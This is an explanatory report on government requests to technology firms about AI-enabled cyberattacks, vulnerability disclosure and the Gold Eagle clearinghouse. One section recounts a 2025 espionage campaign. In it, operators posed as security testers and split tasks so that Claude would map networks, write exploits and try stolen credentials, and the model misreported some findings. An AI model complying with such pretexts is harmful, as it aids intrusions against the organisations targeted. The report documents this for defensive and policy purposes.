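# What governments ask technology and security companies to do against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the terms for sharing data

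## Why do governments need private companies to defend against AI-enabled attacks?

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the attacker uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model to help break into, disrupt or steal from a computer system. The model may draft a fraudulent email, search a network for weak points or write the code that lets the attacker in. Governments want to protect their own systems and critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, hospital and banking systems whose failure would harm the public. They depend on private companies for most of this protection because those companies own most of the networks, write the software, see most of the attacks and build the AI models.

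Governments have long depended on private companies for cyber defense, but the need became more pressing in spring 2026, when frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) began to find software flaws faster than anyone could fix them. The White House asked companies questions that April, and governments have since asked for information, early access to models and operational help. In return, companies have asked for protection from lawsuits, confidentiality and limits on how officials may use what they learn.

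### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could use. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, among other things, contained one for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver confirms which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of a confirmed stretch lay within sensible limits, but did not check the start. An attacker could therefore enter a start about two billion places away from the real data (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The number was too large for the computer's arithmetic, so the system treated the same position as both before and after the data. It then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

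OpenBSD's maintainers did not know about the flaw, so no fix existed. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day. The message built to trigger the crash is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a flaw to break into or disrupt a system. The change to OpenBSD's code that removes the flaw is a patch.

Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic and found the flaw with one of its Claude models. Anthropic told the maintainers privately and described the flaw in public only after they had issued a patch, because publishing it at once would have given the method to attackers as well as defenders. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder by convention waits 90 days before publishing. If a patch arrives sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch to give users time to update.

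Governments often need companies' help because a patch protects only the machines where it is installed. Most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Security teams have to test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many patches require them to take a system out of service for a while. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch to see which piece of code was wrong. Anthropic's model built eight working exploits from 18 security patches for the Firefox browser.

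### What companies hold and governments lack

An official who learns of a flaw in a power company's control system normally cannot repair it. The software maker has to write the patch, and the power company has to install it. Some operators are public bodies, such as municipal water systems, but they too run software that others wrote, often on old equipment and with few security staff. A good deal of that software is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code, and volunteers maintain much of it. A government with good relations with the large technology companies may still have no one to contact about a small program that all those companies rely on.

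Almost all of the relatively few people with the technical knowledge to assess these models work in the private sector, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Private companies can also see attacks as they happen. Security firms and cloud providers monitor their customers' systems. Now that attackers use AI, model developers can see some of their activity too, because every instruction an attacker gives a hosted model passes through the developer's computers.

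### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's experience in 2025 illustrates that last point. In mid-September the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published two months later, attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

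The operators chose the targets. They told the model they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The model mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

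Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The estimate is based on the volume and timing of requests, so it measures the amount of work rather than its importance. People still made the most important decisions, at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, according to a shorter Anthropic account with the same title. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

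The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, from which an outside observer would have learned little about the role of AI. The useful evidence was in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic closed the accounts, informed the authorities and notified affected organisations, but it could see only the use of its own model. If the group also used another developer's model, only that developer could have known.

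### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In the 2025 campaign the AI mainly sped up familiar work. But on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff had used over several weeks to find thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues report that even engineers without security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

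Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to selected defenders, an arrangement the industry calls trusted access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme began with 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

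At the time of the April announcement, over 99 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had found remained unpatched. This was due more to a backlog of reports than to negligence by software makers. Anthropic had found the flaws only weeks earlier, and it had people check the most severe ones before reporting them, to avoid sending maintainers too many false alarms. Many software makers therefore had not yet heard about the flaws in their products.

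By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, but the backlog was slow to clear. According to the programme's first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the obstacle was now the human work of checking, reporting and repairing the flaws, and some open-source maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

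### A criminal zero-day

While defenders worked through these lists, Google found evidence that criminals had begun to use AI for the same purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes an exploit for a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers over the web. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a user enters a password, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks its warning to the tool's maker may have prevented this.

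Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. The exploit's code contained tutorial-style notes typical of language models and an invented severity score. The flaw was also of a type that older automated tools tend to miss. The program's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the security rule, but this did not make the program crash or mishandle data.

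Google did not believe that the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it had the exploit but no record of how someone had made it. Another developer may have that record, or nobody may, if the criminals ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines. In the espionage case, Anthropic had detailed records of the attacker's instructions, but only for one model. Combining this kind of partial evidence is a large part of what governments hope to gain from information sharing.

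### A sudden jump or a steady trend?

How far ahead governments can plan depends on whether Mythos Preview was a surprise. Chris Meserole thinks it should not have been. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support, and told a US House of Representatives hearing on 4 June 2026 that the new models' abilities followed a long-standing trend. In early 2025, researchers forecast that scores on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within a year. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93 percent. Meserole also pointed to earlier discoveries: one flaw in a widely used database in 2024, 15 zero-days that a university team found in spring 2025, and about 20 that Google found that summer.

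By contrast, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, from Forum member Anthropic (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), calls Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits a "step-change". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Meserole's examples mostly concern programming and finding flaws, while the paper concerns turning flaws into attacks. On one set of Firefox flaws, Anthropic's previous model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Steady progress in general skill can apparently take models from almost always failing at a task to doing it routinely.

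Sceptics note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, a point that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses in its review of the evidence. Results on real software vary. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that it attributed to Mythos Preview, yet the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, reported only one new flaw. Because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, a government's agreement with a single developer, or one developer's decision to withhold a model, can delay the spread of the capability but cannot contain it.

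### Attack and defence in late 2026

Defenders have much wider access to strong models than they had in April. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 and other recent models for security professionals who pass its checks. Fixing flaws remains the weak point. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12 percent, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

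These figures cover only reported flaws, so they are not directly comparable with April's 99 percent. They are more comparable with a figure from Jack Cable, a security entrepreneur formerly of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). He told the June hearing that maintainers had fixed 6 percent of the more than 1,500 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. The share of fixed flaws thus doubled in about five months, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled. Some of the reports may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent many of them without an independent check. But the dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, and many users may not have installed them.

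*Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), the Google vice president's statement to the same hearing, identified the criminal case as the only confirmed zero-day that an attacker had developed with AI as of June. She expected that others were already in use and inferred that states were doing significant research of their own. Her count is best read as a minimum because attackers do not report their use of AI, and it predates half a year of new models. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China already has comparable capabilities or is expected to have them within slightly less than a year.

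Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can remove flaws before new code ships, but they say attackers may have the advantage at first. CSIS finds the strongest results for AI-based defence in pilots and controlled settings rather than in wide use. Both sides can now find flaws far faster than a year ago, but the evidence so far suggests that defenders still repair them much more slowly than they can be found.

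### Five kinds of information

When a government asks companies to "share information", it can mean very different things. The main US statute on sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), protects companies that share certain cyber threat information, so a company's risk depends partly on what it shares. It helps to distinguish five kinds of information, listed here roughly from least to most sensitive.

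1. Signs of an attack. These are traces by which another defender could recognise the same attacker, such as an internet address or a piece of malicious code. They reveal little about the company that shares them, beyond the fact that someone attacked it or its customers.

2. Details of an unpatched flaw. A full description of the OpenBSD flaw would have let a reader crash other people's machines. To limit this danger, Anthropic first publishes only a digital fingerprint of each finding, which allows it to prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

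3. Customer data and logs. Logs are records of who used a system and what they did there. They helped Anthropic to reconstruct the espionage campaign, but such records can also contain the names and private messages of people who have nothing to do with an attack.

4. Descriptions of the company's own defences. An account of what a company can detect, what it misses and how long it takes to install patches would help an attacker plan. A regulator or an injured customer might also use it as evidence that the company had been careless.

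5. Unreleased models or their test results. Anyone who obtained a model like Mythos Preview could search for thousands of flaws, including flaws that nobody has yet reported. Test results give away less, but they show what a model can do before its safeguards are ready and tell competitors how far its developer has come.

The order is not strict, since a hospital's logs may be more sensitive than a general description of its firewall. One incident can also involve several kinds of information. A developer that reports an attacker's internet address shares a sign of an attack. If officials then ask for everything the attacker typed, they are asking for customer logs, and if they ask why the developer took so long to notice, the developer's answer will describe its defences.

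## What did the White House ask companies in April 2026, and how did they react?

On 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates US cyber policy, emailed technology companies. It asked 11 questions about their defences against AI-enabled attacks and wanted answers by 1 May. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that obtained the email and the questions, thought companies were unlikely to answer some questions because they would have to reveal sensitive internal details.

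### The email and the meeting

On 15 April, ONCD director Sean Cairncross said his office was in touch with AI and technology companies about Project Glasswing, according to Nextgov's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026). Two days later, the White House held what it called a "productive and constructive" meeting with Anthropic and promised similar talks with other AI companies (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026)). The White House and Anthropic were in court at the time. In February, President Trump had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's software after the company tried to limit its military use, and in March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

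Jennifer Belair, who handled ONCD's external affairs, sent the email. She thanked the recipients for their "collaboration to date", which suggests the office already knew them. The email did not list them, and ONCD did not answer Cybersecurity Dive's requests for comment, so it is unclear which companies received it.

On Tuesday 28 April, White House cyber officials met about 30 industry representatives, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, and discussed some of the questions. Politico's *White House presses tech companies for support on AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), the first report on the outreach, relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom said attendees had been asked to sign non-disclosure agreements. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported two ONCD meetings that week, one with technology and security companies and one with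 trade groups. Politico was probably describing the first.

Non-disclosure agreements would have helped the administration keep its own draft policies out of the press. The week's meetings included "table reads" of draft guidance that could let agencies use Anthropic's models again, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and officials were preparing an executive order on AI security. The text of the agreements does not appear to be public, so it is not known whether officials also promised to keep what the companies told them confidential.

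### Two lists of questions

Politico and Cybersecurity Dive obtained different lists of questions with the same deadline. Neither article reproduces its list in full, but together they describe the questions below.

| Subject | List seen by Cybersecurity Dive | List seen by Politico |
|---|---|---|
| AI in defence | Does the company use AI to detect and respond to attacks? How do AI models fit into its software? | Which systems has it tested with AI so far? |
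| Repairing flaws | How quickly can it find and fix known flaws? What stands in the way of better security? | What does it scan and repair first? Which widely used code projects should come first? How can fixes reach critical infrastructure without alerting attackers? |
| Sharing information | Which channels does it use, and do they have gaps? How could coordination with state and local governments improve? | How should companies share what they find with each other and with the government? |
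| Essential systems | Which networks, hardware and software can it not operate without? How does it isolate them? What would happen if an attacker compromised them? | None reported |
| Government's role | What is the most helpful role for the federal government, for example in a public-private consortium? | What is the most effective role for the government? How can the two sides work together on programmes like Project Glasswing? |

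Cybersecurity Dive concluded that the White House had sent different questions to different groups. The wording fits that explanation, since Cybersecurity Dive's list seems to address companies as operators of large networks, while Politico's seems to address firms that look for and fix flaws. But there may have been other lists, and nobody has reported how ONCD decided who got which list.

### What the answers could be used for, and what a leak could cost

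**Use of AI in defence.** Whether a company uses AI to detect attacks is fairly harmless information. Answers from hundreds of companies would show officials which sectors lack these tools and where to offer trusted access first. The more detailed questions carry more risk. An attacker who learned which product a company relies on could buy it and practise until nothing set off an alarm. A list of the systems a company has tested with AI would also reveal which systems it has not tested.

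Officials need realistic figures on how quickly organizations can install patches before they set deadlines. If most hospitals took 60 days to install a patch, for example, the usual practice of publishing a flaw about 45 days after the patch would leave many of them exposed. In May US officials were considering a three-day patch rule, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Officials Consider Three-Day Patch Rule in Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens told the outlet that three days was already too long against attackers who use AI. He added that agencies cannot patch many older systems quickly, and cannot patch some at all without risking disruption to their work.

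If a company's answer leaked, attackers would learn how long an exploit is likely to keep working against that company. Officials could set a general deadline using sector-wide figures, which would expose individual companies much less.

**Gaps in information sharing.** If banks received warnings promptly but their software suppliers did not, the government could add the suppliers to the distribution list. A leak about such gaps would do limited harm, although an attacker might learn which victims tend to get warnings late. Industry groups have discussed the subject openly. On 14 May, ten trade associations representing banks, chemical distributors, software makers and others published the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). They asked the government to restore regular meetings across sectors and to simplify incident reporting,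 because companies face overlapping deadlines, definitions and forms.

**Which code to secure first.** There is a backlog of repairs, so someone has to decide the order. If companies give good answers, the government could direct money, engineers and AI scans to the components that the most essential services depend on. An open-source project's popularity is usually public. The sensitive information is which component a particular company depends on, and which one its engineers suspect is weak.

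**Sending out fixes quietly.** Attackers can learn from a patch, so every public fix also alerts them. Vendors could give the patch to power companies and hospitals some days before general release, or include it in a routine update without drawing attention to it. Officials could discuss either method openly, but not the schedule for a particular patch, because a leak would tell attackers that a serious flaw exists and who has yet to receive the fix. Early delivery also increases the number of people who know about the flaw before the patch is public.

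If 20 companies each named the same cloud service as a system they cannot operate without, officials would know that one failure could stop all of them, something no company can see alone. They would also know what to restore first in an emergency.

The same answers would give an attacker a list of targets. ONCD also asked how companies separate these systems from their ordinary business networks, and a full reply would describe the barriers an intruder has to cross. A government file of these replies would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than any single company's records, so the harm from a leak grows with the number of companies that answer.

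The White House asked companies **what would happen if those systems were compromised**. Emergency planners could use the answers to trace how one failure leads to another, such as a payment system outage disrupting fuel deliveries, and to decide who should get help first. Criminals could use the same answers to find the company with the most to lose and set a ransom accordingly. Answering in writing also carries a legal risk, because a company could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen the consequences it described.

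The questions on one list ranged from the government's proper role to the company's weakest points. Neither Cybersecurity Dive nor Politico reports that ONCD said who would read the answers or how long it would keep them.

### How companies reacted

Almost everything known about the reactions comes from people who spoke anonymously. All four of Politico's sources said the questions had confused some industry representatives, who found several vague. Two of the four said some representatives were also uncomfortable disclosing internal security practices to the government without a clear justification.

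These complaints concern different questions and would need different remedies. ONCD could have fixed a vague question by rewriting it. To overcome companies' reluctance to disclose information, it would have had to explain why it needed the information and how it would protect it. It is not known how many companies felt this way or whether any refused outright.

The leading AI developers seem to have been more willing. Sources at top AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid what Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls "more draconian steps", and partly to get defensive tools to users more quickly. But these companies were in an unusual position, because the administration was considering whether to make them submit new models for testing before release. Cooperating gave them a chance to influence rules for their own products.

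Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on their new models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, and OpenAI said it had also briefed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The law limits who may attend a classified briefing and what they may repeat. However, these briefings covered the companies' products, so they are weak evidence of whether the companies would have handed over a list of their own essential systems.

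Some executives worried more about delay than about disclosure. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorganChase, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was concerned about the speed of the government's response and the need to coordinate with the private sector. Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026) reported this in mid-May, citing two officials and two industry representatives. In public, the bank said it appreciated the administration's leadership.

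### The case for asking broadly

In April 2026 officials did not know which industries the new models threatened most or how fast those industries could respond. Narrow questions would have required that knowledge. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this "fundamentally an information problem". It argues that the government has no reliable way to understand new capabilities as they emerge, so every policy is reactive. It proposes giving the government early and structured access to what AI developers learn from their own tests, under classification where necessary.

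Cairncross had made a similar case before Mythos Preview existed. While preparing the national cyber strategy that the White House released in March, he told a technology trade group, "We need input from you," because companies knew better than he did where regulation and information sharing caused friction (Cybersecurity Dive). In August he told the Black Hat security conference that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours, and that government and industry needed a flexible structure for sharing information instead (CIO Dive (2026)).

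Open questions can also produce useful answers. Politico reported that some recipients felt the questions lacked clarity, and quoted one that asked, "What is the most effective role for the government?" Two weeks after the deadline, the ten trade associations published a letter with 12 recommendations on much the same subject, including a national assessment of AI-related security risks and more investment in the public catalogue of known flaws. They did not present the letter as a reply to ONCD, but it shows that industry had many proposals to offer on a question that broad.

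The argument from urgency is weaker for the questions about essential systems. Urgency may justify asking what worries a company most, but it does not explain why the company should write down its critical networks and their barriers within eight days, before it knows how officials will store the answer. ONCD could have asked first for policy views and sector-wide figures, then requested details only for a stated purpose. That would have taken longer, and a serious attack might have come first, but companies that distrust a request may not answer it at all.

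### Was ONCD able to lead?

By mid-May, the complaints about the questions had become part of a wider dispute over Cairncross's office. Four current officials and five industry representatives told Politico they feared that he was moving too slowly and lacked the expertise for such a technical problem. One official said that Cairncross and his office were "a little bit over their head".

Cairncross had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and had run a federal foreign aid agency, whereas his two predecessors had spent decades working on digital security in the intelligence community. Two industry representatives said he opened some of the White House meetings with a short introduction and then handed them over to his chief of staff, Lara Smith, who had no background in technology or cyber policy either.

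Critics described different faults. Some thought Cairncross lacked urgency, yet three officials said his office had tried to rush the executive order through before several agencies were comfortable with its wording. The first draft met so much resistance that the office had to start again. Both criticisms could be right if the office had too few people to settle objections early, and critics also complained about staffing. Politico's sources put the team at roughly three dozen, compared with nearly 100 under President Biden. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) gives 85, the number of full-time posts in the president's budget. The lower figure could be consistent with this if many posts were vacant.

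The White House said Cairncross was "doing excellent work" and cited his close cooperation with officials and companies. Some of his critics acknowledged that he had become the administration's main voice on cyber policy, in part because Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, trusted him. His predecessors knew more about the subject but at times struggled to gain influence under Biden. One of them, Chris Inglis, had endorsed Cairncross for the job.

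He also had less help than a national cyber director normally has. CISA, which usually plays a central part in protecting critical infrastructure, had lost staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader. The National Security Council had only a few people working on cyber policy.

Frazier, a legal scholar, partly blames the office's design. Congress created ONCD in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government but gave it few powers of its own, so its influence depends on the president's confidence in the director. He notes that Bessent, rather than Cairncross, reportedly pushed for stronger action after Mythos Preview. Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, as it once did for the US trade representative on trade policy, and he wants the president to pay for more technical experts. In April, the experts would have helped sooner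 than the new authority, because ONCD needed people who could write precise questions and understand the replies.

ONCD continued to deal with AI companies. Trump called off the 21 May signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, then issued a largely similar order in June (CSIS, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in The Information that ONCD was due to host staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the White House in August to review a framework the order called for. But Cairncross appeared to lose influence over AI policy, especially after Trump made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar in October (Cameron and Volz 2026, *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down*).

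Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November. Two sources told Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving on good terms, in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Other officials said that Stephen Miller, by then White House chief of staff, had pushed him out, and one of them said he lacked the credentials for the job (Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026)). Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported that he had lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security. These accounts conflict, so his exit does not show whether the critics in May were right. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director.

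### What became of the answers

As of early December 2026, neither any company's answers nor any ONCD summary of them appears to be public. The number of replies is also unknown.

ONCD has consulted publicly before. In August 2023 it and four other agencies published a request for information on open-source software security in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone could respond until 8 November, and ONCD published its *Open-Source Software Security RFI Summary* (2024) in August 2024. A year-long process would have been far too slow in April 2026, and a public request would have been the wrong way to ask about a company's essential systems. But ONCD could have published a short summary of the policy answers without naming anyone. Companies that replied would then have known that someone had read their answers, and companies that weren't asked could have pointed out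 what was missing.

In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on flaws found by AI and coordinate their responses (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). The group is the nearest thing to a public result of ONCD's April questions, and it resembles the "public-private consortium" they offered as an example. However, the White House presented it as fulfilling the June order, and there is no public evidence that the companies' answers shaped it.

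Some of the people behind the outreach have since left. Isenstadt and Curi reported that Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. If companies answered in April because they trusted particular officials, other people now have those answers, and any unwritten assurance may be hard to enforce.

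## How does the US plan to pool flaws found by AI?

The US government wants AI developers, software makers and infrastructure operators to report the flaws they find to one clearinghouse, whose staff would sort the reports and help get the worst flaws fixed first. President Trump ordered the Treasury to set it up in June 2026, and it opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. Companies can choose whether to take part, and the clearinghouse cannot order them to fix flaws.

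### What members of Congress asked for

On 13 May, almost three weeks before the order, 35 members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, then director of ONCD. They warned that AI systems could find and exploit flaws on a scale that existing processes "are not equipped to handle" (letter published by Rep. Latta's office, 2026). For every flaw, someone has to receive the report, verify it, check whether anyone has already reported it (deduplication), rank it against other flaws and get it fixed.

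The members asked ONCD to bring agencies and industry together, and made seven requests:

1. Write a plan for receiving, verifying, deduplicating and ranking large numbers of reports. The plan should also cover how to protect exploit code and what software makers should tell customers when there is no patch.
2. Identify the software components on which the most important systems depend, without publishing a "target map" for attackers.
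3. Find and fix flaws before adversaries do. Officials should encourage AI developers to give open-source maintainers early access to models, free or at a reduced price. They should also help infrastructure operators to install patches and check that they work, especially where equipment is old or security staff are few.
4. Decide which findings can be public, which should go only to affected makers or vetted defenders, and which should stay in restricted government channels. The members also raised the question of flaws that the government may want to keep for its own operations.
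5. Set up a voluntary framework for trusted access, with rules on who qualifies, what they may do and how a developer can withdraw access.
6. Watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, measure what it costs a model to find a useful flaw, and plan for emergencies such as the theft of a model.
7. Tell Congress which laws stand in the way. The members asked, among other things, whether officials have enough authority for "involuntary patching" when an attack is imminent and ordinary patching is not feasible.

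The members wanted CISA to lead the work on flaws and repairs, with other agencies in support. They asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written plan within 45.

### The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409

The clearinghouse is one part of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. He told the agencies responsible for military and civilian government systems to strengthen their defences within 30 days. CISA was to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. Other provisions cover grants, hiring security specialists and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order also provides for voluntary government access to powerful models before their release, but that part may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

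Section 2(d) of the order put the Treasury secretary in charge of the clearinghouse and gave him 30 days to form it. He has to consult the national cyber director, the head of the Pentagon (through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the homeland security secretary (through the director of CISA). The order does not give the officials he consults a veto.

The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that participants do not all search the same software and neglect the rest. It also finds flaws itself, confirms that they are real, coordinates and prioritizes repairs, and helps distribute patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part through "voluntary collaboration". The order does not require anyone to report flaws or fix them by a deadline, and it sets no penalty for staying out.

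Section 2(d) sets no requirements for how officials must protect the information they receive, although the part on early model access calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and limits on use and disclosure. Under a closing provision, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose report leaked would need some other legal basis for a claim. The administration says the clearinghouse relies on the 2015 Act, but that does not settle how far the law covers it.

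Choosing the Treasury was the clearest departure from the members' letter. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) points out that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos Preview, which may be one reason for the choice. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on handling flaws, told the publication that researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with the existing coordinators, and that the Treasury had no such relationships. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead, since Congress had already given it this role. But rebuilding the depleted agency would take time.

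### The launch of Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse's launch on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. According to its statement (White House, 2026), the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking flaws from several industries, using the government's "existing authorities and resources". The statement gave no figures and named no participating companies.

According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said on a press call that engineers from industry and government would work together to rank and fix flaws, and that AI models such as Mythos would help find them. The clearinghouse was already collecting flaws, but administrators were still building a system for sharing the details without leaks.

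Reports come in through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. Anyone can report a flaw. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, they can use a pseudonym, but this limits how much they can take part in discussing the case.

When the White House launched Gold Eagle, Anthropic said it would participate, but the administration did not name the companies involved, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The administration also had not specified who would run daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

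CISA published a fact sheet a month later. According to the summary in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. This description is narrower than the one officials gave in July, of a joint team that would fix flaws, and may cover only CISA's share of the work. CISA also said that Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts rather than replace them.

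*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that people with an ordinary flaw to report should continue to use VINCE, and that a company under attack should use existing incident-reporting channels. It also advises companies to check the terms of participation before they join, and suggests that a contract could supply protections that the law does not.

Companies also have private alternatives. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws in open-source software and has support from Anthropic and Microsoft. The security firm Chainguard set up Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorganChase. IBM and Red Hat offer a service called Lightwell. Cybersecurity Dive found no clear account of how the government would work with these projects. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expected that "there's going to be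 some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

### The clearinghouse by December 2026

The official accounts from July and August explain the clearinghouse's purpose but do not give the number of flaws it has received, validated or helped to fix, so its results are hard to judge. Moussouris had advised the government to measure repair rates and times to patch before it started, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

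Two of the agencies behind the clearinghouse had only acting heads by then. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, Sabin (2026) reported on 24 November that Jay Clayton was acting national cyber director and meant to stay until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies. Nick Andersen was still acting head of CISA, and senators of both parties opposed the nominee for the permanent post. But CISA was hiring again. Andersen said about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and the agency planned to add at least 600 more.

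In November, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack and did not disclose what the attackers might have seen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). The bureau has no known role in the clearinghouse, so the hack is not evidence that anyone obtained flaw reports. But a company deciding whether to send the Treasury details of an unpatched flaw would probably consider the hack.

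### How one flaw gets from discovery to repair

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in an open-source component. Several companies build this component into programs that control pumps remotely, and a small water utility uses one of those programs. The steps in this hypothetical example follow the procedures that CISA and its partners describe.

At first only the researcher who ran the model knows about the flaw, although the model's developer may be able to see it in its records. A leak at this point would give attackers a zero-day, and defenders would not know to look for it. Attackers could also target the model itself. The members of Congress noted reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview in April through another company's systems. Another researcher or a criminal may also find the same flaw independently, so even perfect secrecy protects the utility only for a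 while.

Lorenc expects most researchers who find a flaw to go straight to the software's maintainers rather than think of the government first. If a researcher reports it through VINCE instead, staff at the Software Engineering Institute and CISA can also learn of it. A leak would then do much more harm, because an intruder who broke into the database could take details of unpatched flaws in many products. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects and companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

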